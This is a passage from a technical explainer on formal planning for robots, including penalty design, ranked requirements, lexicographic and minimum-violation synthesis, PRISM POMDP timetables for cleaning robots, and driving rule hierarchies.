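Premise 1 fails for an empty battery, since the harm is that someone has to carry the robot back to its station, and this has an ordinary price. A hard requirement is still a good choice, because some timetables are certain to keep the battery charged, and the engineer then doesn't need to work out a penalty. If a fault makes compliance impossible, a penalty is a sensible fallback.

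A room's floor can be more or less overdue for cleaning, so a penalty seems right. The hygiene limit itself is a clear threshold, which Ramirez and colleagues would treat as a requirement. However, the flag in the cleaning model only roughly approximates that limit, and Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for such proxies. Schnittka and Gleirscher's approach fits this distinction because they penalize the flag during synthesis and check the real limit afterwards.

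Premise 1 is strongest for a collision with a person, but a hard requirement may be impossible to combine with cleaning. In the four-step school, the good schedule had a total of 1,002 and the idle one 4,756. If each run of the good schedule has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone, a hard requirement leaves only the idle schedule, and any penalty above about 3.8 billion has the same result. With a penalty of 10,000,000, the risk of a collision adds only 10 to the expected total, so the robot cleans.

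The engineer can still make part of this requirement hard by banning robots from rooms in use, which a timetable can guarantee. For the remaining risk, a bound seems better than a penalty alone, because the school can debate "one in a million per run" more easily than a penalty of "10,000,000". It can then add a penalty so that reducing the risk below the bound still counts in the optimization. With a penalty of 10,000,000, halving a one-in-a-million risk justifies up to 5 extra units of cost.

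## Ranking several soft requirements

When the penalties for several requirements are added into one total, their relative sizes determine which requirement the strategy violates if it can't meet them all. Schnittka and Gleirscher use two levels of penalty. An empty battery, a bad finish and an hour in an occupied room each carry a penalty of 10,000,000, while an hour in which a room's dirt flag is on carries 10,000. Energy use adds a few units per step, so it has the lowest priority.

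### Why equal penalties worked badly

Schnittka and Gleirscher stopped using equal penalties because a flag, unlike an empty battery, shows only that a requirement might be broken. They don't describe how the strategies produced with equal penalties behaved, but some arithmetic suggests what probably went wrong.

A good timetable reduces the battery penalty to zero, but no timetable can do this for the flag penalty. With five rooms and one robot, at least four flags each have a probability of 0.05 or more of being on at every step. Over 24 steps, the expected total is at least 4 × 24 × 0.05 = 4.8 *flagged room-hours* (one room with its flag on for one hour). If each flagged room-hour carried a penalty of 10,000,000, even the best timetable would have an expected dirt penalty of at least 48,000,000, and a robot could reduce it by breaking a rule it could easily have kept.

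Suppose pupils are using room 2 for the next three hours, and no robot has been there for the last eleven. A robot next door can wait until the room is free, or it can go in now for one hour and come back when the room is free. If it waits, the flag is on with probabilities of about 46%, 49% and 51% over the three hours, or 1.46 expected flagged room-hours. If it goes in now, the probabilities are 0%, 5% and about 10%, or 0.15. Going in now therefore avoids 1.31 expected flagged room-hours. With both penalties set to 10,000,000, this avoids about 13,100,000 in flag penalties but adds 10,000,000 for entering an occupied room, so the robot goes in. With a flag penalty of 10,000, going in avoids only 13,100, so the robot waits.

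### How far apart the levels must be

One violation at the upper level counts as much as 1,000 flagged room-hours (10,000,000 / 10,000). Five rooms can produce at most 120 flagged room-hours in 24 hours, so dirt in this building can never outweigh a single certain violation at the upper level. With 42 rooms the maximum would be 1,008, and dirt could outweigh the violation.

Rooms times hours is a cautious upper limit on flagged room-hours. At most one flag can come on per step, so at most k flags are on after k steps. A 24-step schedule then has at most 1 + 2 + … + 24 = 300 flagged room-hours, however large the building is, and the total can't pass 1,000 until the schedule has 45 steps. But this lower limit would no longer hold if an engineer changed the model so that several flags could come on together, and it is easier to allow for rooms times hours from the start.

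The same reasoning works for any number of levels. Number them from the bottom, and let wᵢ be the penalty at level i, nᵢ the largest possible number of violations at that level in one run, and S the largest possible saving in operating cost. If every violation is either certain or impossible, one violation at level i must outweigh everything below it:

wᵢ > S + n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nᵢ₋₁wᵢ₋₁

An easy way to satisfy this is to choose w₁ just above S and multiply the weight by n + 1 from each level to the next, where n is the number of possible violations at the lower level.

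Chance makes the gaps much wider, for the same reason that it raised the threshold for a single requirement. If two strategies' expected numbers of violations at a level can differ by as little as δ, the left-hand side becomes δ · wᵢ, and the factor between levels rises from n + 1 to n/δ + 1. The table shows both cases for a maximum energy saving of 96 and up to 120 violations per level:

| Level | Violations certain or impossible | Differences as small as 0.01 |
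|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 9,700 |
| 2 | 11,737 | about 116 million |
| 3 | about 1.4 million | about 1.4 × 10¹² |
| 4 | about 172 million | about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 5 | about 21 billion | about 2.0 × 10²⁰ |

The last number is too large for double-precision arithmetic, which has about 16 significant digits. Adding a level-1 penalty of 9,700 to a total of 2.0 × 10²⁰ leaves the stored total unchanged, so the lower levels would have no effect.

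Counting each requirement at most once per run makes the penalties grow more slowly. With one requirement per level, n is 1, and without randomness the penalties only have to double from one level to the next.

### Settling one level at a time

An engineer can avoid these numbers altogether by using *lexicographic* optimisation, named after the way a dictionary orders words: the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. For the cleaning robots the procedure would be:

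1. Find the lowest achievable expected number of violations at the top level.
2. Among the strategies that achieve it, find the lowest expected number of flagged room-hours.
3. Among the strategies that achieve both, find the one that uses the least energy.

Optimising one level at a time needs no exchange rate between batteries and dirt, and it gives the same order in a building of any size. It requires one optimisation per level instead of a single optimisation overall. In an MDP with a schedule of fixed length, the engineer can apply each restriction by deleting the actions in every state that don't achieve the minimum just found, so the later problems are smaller than the first. POMDPs are harder because PRISM may return only a range for the minimum, which can leave it unclear which strategies are tied.

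Strict priority also has a drawback that better software wouldn't fix. Suppose the charger sometimes fails, and two timetables are left:

| Timetable | Probability of an empty battery | Expected flagged room-hours |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.001 | 40 |
| Q | 0.002 | 5 |

Lexicographic optimisation selects P, which adds 35 flagged room-hours every day to prevent one stranded robot in a thousand days. With the study's penalties, applied once per empty battery, P totals 410,000 and Q totals 70,000, so Q is the better choice, and most schools would probably agree. The upper penalty would have to exceed 350,000,000 for P to have the lower total. Lexicographic optimisation in effect sets an infinite exchange rate between requirements, which suits requirements that a strategy can meet with certainty better than risks that it can only reduce.

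### Driving rules that conflict

Most of the work on ranked requirements comes from automated driving, where rules often conflict. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, give an example from Singapore's official driving handbooks. Drivers should leave a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and they must not cross a solid double white line. If a vehicle is badly parked beside such a line in a narrow lane, a car can't pass it without breaking one of the two rules.

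*Minimum-violation synthesis* assigns each rule a penalty for breaking it and ranks the rules in levels. In a driving example, avoiding collisions is at the top, followed by staying on the road. Keeping clear of other vehicles and staying in the correct lane share the bottom level. The penalty for a rule is the time the car spends in states that break it, plus one for each forbidden move between states. The planner takes a weighted sum of the penalties within each level and gives higher levels strict priority over lower ones. Travel time comes last.

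Every route to the goal has a list of four numbers instead of one. Passing too close to the parked car for two seconds on a 30-second trip gives (0, 0, 2, 30). Crossing the line for three seconds on a 28-second trip gives (0, 0, 3, 28), and driving over the pavement for one second might give (0, 1, 0, 25). The first route ranks best, although it is the slowest.

In this setting, strict priority adds almost no computation. Earlier methods combined the road model with an automaton that tracks the rules and can grow exponentially with the length of the formulas. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues instead attach the list of numbers to each move in the original model, which stays the same size. They then run an ordinary shortest-path search, such as Dijkstra's algorithm, comparing lists in dictionary order. Each rule must be an "always" statement about the current state and the next one. That form still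 covers all the rules of the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars.

The method requires every action to have exactly one outcome, so it doesn't apply to MDPs in general. It would suit the detailed cleaning model with dirt counters, which has no randomness, if that model were small enough to search.

### Turning a ranking into one reward

A car that replans several times a second may not have time to work through the levels one by one. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) converts the ranking into a single reward that a standard optimiser can maximise. With three rules, the best trajectories satisfy all of them, followed by those that satisfy rules 1 and 2, then rules 1 and 3, then only rule 1. A trajectory that satisfies only rule 1 still outranks one that satisfies rules 2 and 3 but not rule 1. N rules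 give 2ᴺ ranks, and without this single reward a planner would, in the worst case, have to solve a separate problem for each rank.

Each rule i has a *robustness* ρᵢ, which measures how comfortably the trajectory satisfies it and is negative if the trajectory breaks it. Veer and colleagues define the reward as

R = Σ [ aᴺ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ · step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N ]

where step(ρᵢ) is 1 if the trajectory satisfies rule i and 0 otherwise, a is a number above 2, and every ρᵢ lies between −a/2 and a/2. They prove that a trajectory with a better rank always has a higher reward. Take a rule with weight aᵐ. The weights of all the rules below it are a, a², …, aᵐ⁻¹, which add up to less than aᵐ − a because a is above 2. Satisfying the more important rule is therefore worth more than satisfying all the others, with at least a to spare. The average robustness can't differ by more than a between two trajectories, so it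 can't close that gap and matters only between trajectories of the same rank.

This restriction on robustness is important because, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues warn, a planner rewarded for satisfying the top rule by a wide margin might take a car off the road just to stay further from other vehicles.

For road driving, the rules in order of importance are:

1. no collision
2. don't cross a solid lane line
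3. don't cross a dashed lane line
4. be aligned with the lane at the end of the planned stretch
5. drive at 2 m/s or more
6. drive at 15 m/s or less

With a = 2.01, the weights run from 2 for the last rule to 66 for the first. For junctions, Veer and colleagues add a rule between rules 3 and 4 that requires the car to stop at a stop sign for at least one second.

The planner first scores 6⁵ = 7,776 rough trajectories, made by combining braking or accelerating with three steering angles, and then improves the best one in ten small steps. The car carries out the first action and plans again. In simulation it faced six situations:

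| Situation | What the car did | Rule it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead, too close to stop, gap in the left lane | changed lanes | dashed line |
| The same, but no gap | overtook on the shoulder | solid line |
| The same, but slow enough to stop | stopped | minimum speed |
| Double-parked car, lane partly free | passed within its lane | none |
| Stop sign, crossing car close by | stopped and let it pass | minimum speed |
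| Stop sign, crossing car far away | stopped for a second and went first | minimum speed |

Computing a plan took about a tenth of a second on average and at most 0.133 seconds. Nobody retuned the planner between situations, which is the main advantage over hand-picked weights. But the test covered only six constructed scenes, and the planner was given the other cars' movements in advance.

The proof uses a sudden step from 0 to 1, but the optimiser needs a smooth function, so the program uses a steep S-shaped curve instead. As a result, a rule that the trajectory only just satisfies earns only half its weight. With the settings Veer and colleagues use to plot a two-rule example, a trajectory that just satisfies rule 1 (ρ₁ = 0) and clearly breaks rule 2 (ρ₂ = −1) has a reward of about 1.5. One that slightly breaks rule 1 (ρ₁ = −0.2) and clearly satisfies rule 2 (ρ₂ = 1) has a reward of about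 2.4, so it ranks higher even though it breaks the more important rule. A safety margin in the top rule reduces this danger, and Veer and colleagues include one by requiring the car to stay out of a 10-by-4-metre zone around other vehicles.

Random outcomes would be a bigger problem. Weights that double are enough when the planner knows whether a trajectory breaks a rule. If it maximised the *expected* reward instead, avoiding a solid line would be worth 33 and avoiding a certain collision 66, so the car would accept a collision risk of almost 50% to stay off the line. Veer and colleagues leave uncertainty to future work. Weights for an MDP would need the much wider spacing in the right-hand column of the earlier table.

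### When every strategy eventually fails

A ranking can also become useless because chance makes all strategies equally bad. In a minimal example from Guo and Zavlanos, a robot shuttles forever between a base and one other place, where there is a 1% chance of an obstacle on each visit. Its task is to keep returning to the base and never meet an obstacle. It is certain to meet one eventually, so the probability of success is 0. The probability is also 0 for a robot that meets an obstacle on half its visits. PRISM 4.3.1, the version they tested, reports a maximum probability of 0 and returns no strategy for such a task.

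To minimise how *often* things go wrong instead, they divide a run into the journey to a region where the robot can do its rounds, and the rounds themselves. They limit the risk of the journey. For the rounds, the planner minimises the expected cost of one round plus a penalty d times the probability that the robot enters a bad state during it. If the journey fails with probability at most γ₁ and each round with probability at most γ₂, the probability of N rounds without a bad state is at least (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)ᴺ. With γ₁ = 0.1 and γ₂ = 0.05, it is at least about 54% for ten rounds. This probability still falls to 0 as the number of rounds grows, but a strategy with a smaller γ₂ now scores better.

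They considered limiting γ₂ as well but decided against it, because a suitable limit is hard to guess and a wrong one leaves the planner without a solution.

But the penalty turned out to be hard to guess too. In the main test, a robot had to patrol three corners of a 5-by-5 grid. When it drove forward, it drifted sideways one time in five. The centre cell held an obstacle with probability 0.9, and four cells around one of the corners each held one with probability 0.01. Guo and Zavlanos simulated 1,000 runs for each setting, always with a limit of 0.1 on the risk of the journey:

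| Penalty d | Calculated risk per round | Runs that completed a round |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.05 | 852 |
| 280 | 0.85 | 117 |
| 270 | 0.98 | 4 |

Cutting the penalty by a tenth turned a fairly careful robot into one that almost always crashed. The listed failures rose from 106 to 997, though the first figure seems to leave out 42 runs that reached the region but never completed a round. The likely reason is that a bad state ends the round in the model, so a robot that crashes early avoids the cost of the remaining journey. Below a certain penalty, crashing has a lower total cost than patrolling. The example of the car that crashes to avoid the cost of waiting shows the same mistake.

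Guo and Zavlanos also deal with what happens after a violation. Planners usually stop the robot at that point, since it can no longer satisfy the formula. Their robot instead takes the action that returns it to the task with the smallest expected breach of the rules, measured by how many facts about its surroundings would have had to be different. It then carries on as if it had complied. A cleaning robot that has strayed into an occupied room could use such a rule to leave and resume its schedule, but a robot with an empty battery could not.

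### Who decides the order

All of these methods take the ranking as given. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, discuss where it might come from. The rules themselves can come from traffic law, local culture or what customers expect. Some priorities are much the same everywhere, and developers can refine this base for a particular jurisdiction using empirical studies or data on local driving.

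This kind of data calls for some caution because it records what drivers do, including their bad habits. It also can't determine who should bear a risk. For the cleaning robots, the school and the hygiene authority are the natural choice to set the order, and the engineer can work out penalties that enforce it. The engineer should then translate the penalties back into concrete trade-offs. Few people can judge whether "10,000,000 and 10,000" are the right penalties, but a head teacher may well have an opinion on whether an hour in an occupied classroom is as bad as 1,000 flagged room-hours.

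Even a sensible ranking can give results that its designers dislike. Xiao and colleagues' planner starts by requiring all the rules. If no trajectory satisfies them, it relaxes the least important group, then the next group on its own, then both together, and so on, through up to 2ᴺ combinations of N groups. In one of their three scenarios, the car meets a parked vehicle, a moving one and two pedestrians. Relaxing only the minimum speed rule produced a solution in which the car stopped behind the parked vehicle. This was correct under their ranking, but they decided that it "might not be a desirable behavior" and relaxed the rules on lane keeping and comfort as well. The car then drove round the obstacle, leaving its lane slightly.

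Veer and colleagues count the same behaviour, stopping behind a stationary car, as a success. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues' method couldn't produce it as the final result, because it compares only routes that reach the goal. Xiao and colleagues seem to have wanted to trade requirements off against each other, so that a little lane-crossing is better than a long wait, but strict priority doesn't allow such trade-offs.

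When two rules share a priority level, violations of one can again be traded against violations of the other, and the terms depend on the formula that combines them. Xiao and colleagues score each violation from 0 to 1 and compare the worst score on the level, while Wongpiromsarn and colleagues add the violations up. Suppose one trajectory scores 0.35 on both lane keeping and speed, and another scores 0.4 on lane keeping and 0 on speed. The first ranks higher by worst score, but the second ranks higher by sum because its total is 0.4 rather than 0.7.

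Rules on the same level are *equivalent*, whereas two rules are *incomparable* if nobody has said how they relate. Xiao and colleagues build on *rulebooks*, an earlier framework that allows incomparable rules. Suppose the school has never decided whether cleaning the toilets on time matters more than staying out of a classroom in use. If one timetable breaks the first rule and another breaks the second, the planner has no basis for choosing between them.

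Penalties hide this problem, because any two numbers are either equal or in some order. Assigning 10,000,000 to both rules makes an hour of one violation exactly as bad as an hour of the other, even if the engineer meant to leave the question open. Xiao and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring every pair of rules to be ranked or equivalent, since their planner must determine what to relax next.

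Xiao and colleagues report that the inventors of rulebooks instead listed every complete ranking that agrees with the partial one. Two incomparable rules give two rankings, and six mutually incomparable rules give 720, so this works only if most of the order is already settled. For the school, the engineer would synthesise one timetable for each ranking, and the school would need to compare them and choose one only if they differ.

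## Tuning the penalties and checking the resulting strategy

Well-chosen penalties make a good timetable likely but don't guarantee one. PRISM minimises expected penalties in a model that represents dirt with random flags, and it only approximates the minimum because the model is a POMDP. An error in the reward code, such as the final-state penalty that never applied, also produces no warning. Schnittka and Gleirscher therefore treat each synthesised timetable as a candidate and check it against every requirement.

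### From a strategy to a single path

The check uses the induced model, in which the strategy fixes every choice. According to PRISM's manual, the switch `-exportstrat` writes this model to a file, and `-test:strat` repeats the original query on it to confirm that the strategy achieves the value it should. Neither is enough here, because the exported model would still contain flags instead of dirt levels.

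Schnittka and Gleirscher build their own induced model from the version with exact dirt counters, and allow each move only at the times when the strategy chooses it. For example, suppose the strategy keeps robot 1 at its station and sends robot 2 to room 1 at steps 8 and 10 only. The line for that combined move in the time module becomes:

```
[at0_1] !error_or_final & (t=8 | t=10) -> (t'=min(t+1,T));
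```

This works because the strategy is just a timetable. With the flags gone, nothing in the model is random, so the induced model has exactly one path. For the simplified building in the parameter study, it has 23 states and 23 transitions, compared with 4,879 states and 35,014 transitions in the model used for synthesis. Checking all 13 formulas takes about a second. Because there is only one path, a requirement that holds "with probability 1" holds on that path, so a short script that steps through the timetable would give the same answers.

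### The six checks

For one robot with its station at position 0, and one room with dirt level d, the checks are:

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| The robot is at its station at time T | `P>=1 [ F (t=T & x=0) ]` |
| Its final charge is at least the starting threshold | `P<=0 [ F (t=T & c<c_start) ]` |
| The room's final dirt is at most the starting threshold | `P<=0 [ F (t=T & d>d_start) ]` |
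| The battery is never empty | `P<=0 [ F c=0 ]` |
| The dirt never reaches the room's limit | `P<=0 [ F d>=limit ]` |
| The robot is not in room 2 at nine o'clock | `P<=0 [ F (t=9 & x=2) ]` |

The last line needs a copy for every room and every hour in which people use that room. `P<=0` means the event has probability zero.

Two of these formulas differ from the ones in the paper. The paper's formula for final dirt requires the probability of finishing below the threshold to be zero, so it would reject a clean building and accept a dirty one. Its formula for final charge uses ≤ where the wording, "at least", needs <, so it would reject a robot that ends the day with exactly the charge it started with, even though that robot could repeat its timetable forever. Both are probably misprints, since Schnittka and Gleirscher report many timetables that passed.

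### Whether the timetable can repeat

The two starting thresholds describe the states from which the robots can begin a cycle. Schnittka and Gleirscher call these states the *recurrence area*. A timetable can repeat if it works from every state in the area and ends in the area after T steps.

They check only the worst state, in which every battery and every room is at its threshold. One check is enough because the moves depend only on the time. A robot that starts with more charge makes the same moves and has at least as much charge at every step, and a room that starts cleaner is never dirtier than it would have been had it started at the threshold.

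The four-step school from earlier shows why the thresholds matter. In the good schedule, the robot visits the room at times 1 and 3 and is back at its station at time 4, when the room has one unit of dirt. If the engineer sets the dirt threshold to 0 because the room is clean on the first morning, this schedule fails the check. It passes with a threshold of 1, since the first visit removes the extra unit.

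Schnittka and Gleirscher found suitable thresholds by examining the finished timetable or by trying a list of likely values, and they left a better method to future work. For a fixed timetable, an engineer could avoid the guesswork by starting with full batteries and clean rooms and running the cycle several times in a row. Each cycle then starts with no more charge and no less dirt than the one before. Charge and dirt are whole numbers within fixed ranges, so the run must soon either reach a cycle that ends exactly as it began, in which case the timetable can repeat forever, or break a requirement. If it breaks one, no other starting condition would help, because none is better than full batteries and clean rooms.

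In the main experiment, with five rooms and one robot, the synthesised timetable passed every check. For two robots, Schnittka and Gleirscher halved the battery capacity to keep the model small. In the resulting timetable, each robot patrolled its own set of rooms.

### The parameter study

Schnittka and Gleirscher then tested how the settings affect the timetable. They used a simplified building with four rooms, one station and one robot, and varied three things:

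- the dirt penalty, with ten values from 1 to 3,162
- the probability per step that a room's flag comes on, from 0.02 to 0.16
- the grid resolution, from 1 to 4

The paper reports 400 runs, 100 for each resolution, but the listed values give only 320 combinations because they include eight probabilities instead of ten. The runs took about eight hours in total, which fits 400 runs better, so the list may be missing two probabilities.

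Each run produced a timetable, which they classified as incorrect, correct for a single cycle, or correct and able to repeat. The results for the best timetable at each resolution were:

| Grid resolution | Synthesis time per run | Energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 5 seconds | 84 |
| 2 | about 16 seconds | 64 |
| 3 | about 60 seconds | 64 |
| 4 | about 200 seconds | 36 |

The building and the range of penalties were the same at every resolution, so the fall from 84 to 36 comes entirely from better approximation. PRISM also produced more distinct timetables at resolution 4, whereas many different settings led to the same timetable on the coarser grids.

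### Why low penalties save energy

Lower dirt penalties reduced energy use considerably, but below some point the timetables became incorrect. Suppose cleaning a distant room takes a special trip with three steps away from the station. The trip adds 9 to the total under the energy costs described earlier. If the room's flag comes on with probability 0.02, one visit halfway through a 24-step schedule cuts its expected flagged room-hours from about 5.2 to 2.7. Leaving aside any rooms the robot cleans on the way, the trip is worthwhile only if the dirt penalty is above 9 / 2.5, or about 3.6. The robot therefore makes the trip with a penalty of 6, but with a penalty of 1 or 3 it stays at its station and the room exceeds its limit.

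The direction of the effect is the same in any building. Let D(σ) be the expected number of flagged room-hours, and suppose that σ₁ is optimal for a penalty K₁ and σ₂ for a larger penalty K₂. Each strategy has the lowest total at its own penalty:

C(σ₁) + K₁ · D(σ₁) ≤ C(σ₂) + K₁ · D(σ₂)

C(σ₂) + K₂ · D(σ₂) ≤ C(σ₁) + K₂ · D(σ₁)

Adding the two lines gives (K₂ − K₁) · (D(σ₁) − D(σ₂)) ≥ 0, so D(σ₁) ≥ D(σ₂). The first line then implies that C(σ₁) ≤ C(σ₂). Lowering the penalty therefore never increases energy use or reduces expected dirt, if the tool finds the true optimum.

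The penalty does not encode the hygiene limit. When the penalty is high, the robot keeps cleaning rooms that are already clean enough, because every visit still lowers the expected number of flags. As the engineer lowers the penalty, the robot drops unnecessary visits and uses less energy, until it drops a necessary one. This is why the correct, repeating timetable that used the least energy bordered those that fail to repeat.

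The robot is probably most likely to skip needed visits near the end of the schedule, because PRISM stops counting penalties when the schedule ends. With a flag probability of 0.05, one visit at step 12 of 24 saves about 4.5 flagged room-hours, while a visit at step 22 saves about 1.9. The late visit also leaves a cleaner room for the next cycle, but the total excludes this benefit. A robot that skips the late visit may meet every requirement for one day and start the next with rooms that are too dirty.

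### The suggested settings

Schnittka and Gleirscher suggest a dirt penalty of about 300, a flag probability of about 40% per step summed over all rooms, and a higher grid resolution. In the four-room building, this flag probability is 10% per room. They warn that these values may not suit other layouts and that different settings might give better timetables.

They observed that low probabilities lead the robot to clean less regularly, but they don't explain why a middling value works best. One possible reason is that the probability affects how much the planner gains from spacing visits evenly. Take one room and one visit in a 24-step schedule. A visit at step 12 divides the day evenly, while a visit at step 6 leaves the room alone for the remaining 18 steps. The uneven timetable adds this many expected flagged room-hours:

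| Flag probability per step | Extra flagged room-hours |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.51 |

If the probability is very low, the flag seldom comes on, however long the room goes without a visit. If it is very high, the flag comes on almost at once, so the total depends on how many visits the robot makes and hardly at all on their timing. The effect peaks at a probability between 0.08 and 0.09, or about 34% over four rooms. This is close to the suggested 40%, but the match could be partly luck because it comes from one comparison for one room.

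An engineer with a different building would have to repeat the search by synthesising a timetable for each combination of settings, discarding those that fail the checks, and keeping the one that uses the least energy. Even a fine-grained search would miss timetables that no choice of penalties can produce.

### Why PRISM needs a grid

The grid resolution had a large effect in the study because PRISM computes values only for a grid of beliefs. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) summarise the known limits in *Computing the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*. No algorithm can compute the highest probability of reaching a target in every POMDP, or even approximate it to within one third. For a fixed number of steps, deciding whether some strategy achieves a given total reward is possible but PSPACE-complete, so all known algorithms can take time exponential in the size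 of the model.

The cleaning model falls in the second group because its schedule ends at T, so only finitely many beliefs can occur. The belief about the flags depends only on how long ago a robot last visited each room, which gives at most 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations for four rooms and 24 steps. A model with exact counters has nearly the same combinations, and Schnittka and Gleirscher introduced the flags to avoid such counters. If PRISM tracked every belief exactly, it would in effect be tracking the counters again. A coarse grid reduces the number of beliefs it has to track.

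The grid grows quickly too. If n states produce the same observation, a grid of resolution M has

(M + n − 1)! / (M! · (n − 1)!)

points for that observation. When the robot is at its station, the four flags have up to 16 combinations, which gives 16, 136, 816 and 3,876 points at resolutions 1 to 4. At resolution 10, the current default, there would be about 3.3 million.

Norman and colleagues guarantee that the approximation converges as the grid becomes finer, as long as rewards are non-negative and the total is always finite, but they give no bound on the error at any particular resolution. The cleaning model meets both conditions. Schnittka and Gleirscher deal with the missing bound by keeping the resolution just high enough to find at least one good timetable and relying on the checks to reject bad ones. A coarse grid can still lead to a timetable that wastes energy, but the checks reject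 any timetable that breaks a requirement in the model with counters.

### When a large penalty hides a small saving

A saving of a few units of energy may disappear next to a penalty of 10,000,000, depending on how the tool computes the total.

For an ordinary MDP, PRISM uses *value iteration* by default. It starts with a rough value for each state and repeatedly recalculates every value from those of the states that can follow. According to PRISM's *Solution methods and options*, by default it stops when no value changes by more than one part in a million from one round to the next. If it hasn't stopped after 10,000 rounds, it reports an error.

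This rule can leave out a lot if the model has loops. Suppose a robot blocks a busy corridor while it tries to dock. Each attempt adds a penalty of 10,000,000 and succeeds with probability 0.01, so the expected total is 1,000,000,000. PRISM stops when a round adds less than a millionth of that, or 1,000. Each later round would have added 99% as much as the one before, so the skipped rounds would have added about 100,000 in total. The result is accurate to 0.01%, but the error could easily hide an energy saving of 20. With a penalty of 100, the error would be only about 1.

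The problem arises only when the best strategy still incurs the penalty. If some strategy avoids the penalty completely, its total contains only the ordinary costs, and the tolerance is a millionth of this much smaller number. For models with loops, PRISM also offers *interval iteration*, which computes lower and upper bounds on the answer, and the gap between them limits the remaining error.

The cleaning model has no loops before the final state, because the clock advances at every step. After n rounds of value iteration, the values up to n steps before the end are final. Once the calculation reaches the start, the values stop changing, so the stopping rule leaves no error however large the penalties are.

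Loops cause further trouble in POMDPs. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) identifies them as a weakness of existing search methods for problems with no time limit, and proposes an algorithm that handles them. On the PRISM forum, Alberto described a POMDP with two fully observable states for which a development version of PRISM 4.7 returned a maximum probability of 0.5, plus or minus 0.5. The same model, treated as an MDP, gave 1. The POMDP result covers every possible probability from 0 to 1, so an engineer should check the width of the range as well as its midpoint.

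Interpolation between grid points can hide small reductions in the penalty, even without loops. Suppose exactly one of two rooms is dirty, each with probability 0.5, and the robot has time to clean only one. It has an even chance of choosing the right room, so with a dirt penalty of 10,000 the expected penalty for the next step is 5,000. A grid of resolution 1 contains only the two points where the robot is certain which room is dirty. At each of these points it cleans that room and incurs no penalty, so interpolation gives an average of 0, as if the robot were going to find out which room is dirty before choosing.

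The error of 5,000 is much larger than any possible difference in energy, and it could make PRISM choose the wrong timetable. At resolution 2, the belief "half and half" is a grid point, and the value is correct. A smaller dirt penalty also reduces the error. At 300, the error is 150, which may partly explain why such a moderate penalty did well in the study.

In the cleaning model, the penalty of 10,000,000 doesn't contribute to this error because it applies to batteries, positions and room use, which the strategy can observe. PRISM averages states that have the same charge and differ only in their flags, so a plan that keeps the battery from running out in one of them does so in all of them. Therefore, only the dirt penalty needs to be kept small when the grid is coarse.

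### How far the method scales

The largest instance that Schnittka and Gleirscher report has three robots, 11 rooms and batteries with six units of charge. PRISM took 15 hours to compute a 12-hour schedule for it, using an approximate model with about 690,000 states and 11.8 million transitions. They ran PRISM on one core of a desktop computer with 12 GB of memory, so better hardware would help. Separate parameter settings can also run in parallel.

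Still, 15 hours is too long for a school that changes its room bookings overnight. If that figure covers a single setting, trying 100 settings one after another would take about two months. The time depends heavily on the number of rooms, the length of the schedule and the battery capacity, and they expect performance to differ for more complicated layouts.

A larger model can also answer a useful planning question. If the best timetable leaves a robot idle throughout, the building needs fewer robots.

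### What a passed check leaves open

Schnittka and Gleirscher haven't proved a general link between the flags and the counters. They propose checking whether a flag is always at least as likely to be on as the corresponding counter is to reach its limit, which would make the flags a cautious substitute. Taken literally, this condition can't hold for every timetable. If a room has a limit of 12 and a robot leaves it alone for 12 steps, the room's counter is certain to be at the limit, but a flag that turns on with probability 0.05 per step has only a 46% chance of being on.

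The missing proof matters less because every accepted timetable has passed the check with real counters, so a poor match between flags and counters can't let a bad timetable through. A poor match does make a good timetable harder to find, and the search may return none at all.

A more serious uncertainty is whether the counters match the building. The model assumes that dirt builds up at a constant rate, one visit cleans a room completely, and every move takes exactly one step. The induced model makes the same assumptions, so the check can't detect an error in them. For example, a room that the timetable leaves uncleaned for 11 hours reaches 11 units of dirt, just below its limit of 12, and passes the check. If dirt builds up 10% faster than expected, the room reaches 12.1 units and exceeds the limit every day.

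The timetables that use the least energy are the most vulnerable to such errors because they include only the necessary visits. Since a check takes only about a second, an engineer can repeat it with faster dirt build-up, slower charging or a smaller battery, and choose a timetable that uses slightly more energy but passes every test.

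## Methods that keep the constraint explicit

Schnittka and Gleirscher have to check every timetable afterwards because a penalty discourages violations but does not prevent them. Other methods give the planner the requirement as a constraint, so any strategy they return meets it in the model. The engineer does not have to choose a penalty, but these methods may place restrictions on the model, take longer to compute or return no strategy.

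### A limit on risk inside the query

Suppose the library robot may skid on at most 5% of its trips. The short route averages 2.5 minutes with a 10% risk of a skid, and the long route takes 6 minutes with no risk. In PRISM, the limit can go directly into the query:

```
multi(R{"minutes"}min=? [ C ], P<=0.05 [ F skidded ])
```

This gives the lowest expected time among all strategies with a risk of at most 5%, which is 4.25 minutes. At the dock, the robot tosses a fair coin and takes the short route on heads and the long one on tails.

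PRISM's *Multi-objective Properties* calls this a numerical query. An *achievability* query contains only limits, and is true if some single strategy meets them all. A *Pareto* query contains only quantities to optimise, and PRISM returns an approximate curve of the best trade-offs. Bounds inside `multi` need only one strategy that satisfies them together, whereas an ordinary bound must hold for every strategy.

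Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Quantitative Multi-Objective Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, illustrate the difference between verification and numerical queries with a machine that has two jobs to do. It can do each job fast, using 1 unit of time and 20 of energy with a 10% chance of failure, or slowly, using 3 units of time and 10 of energy with no chance of failure. The machine must be certain to finish and may use at most 20 units of energy on average. A verification query checks whether every strategy meets these requirements, and it returns false because some strategies use more energy. A numerical query finds the shortest expected time among the strategies that do meet them, which is 6 units, with both jobs done slowly.

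### How the tool finds the strategy

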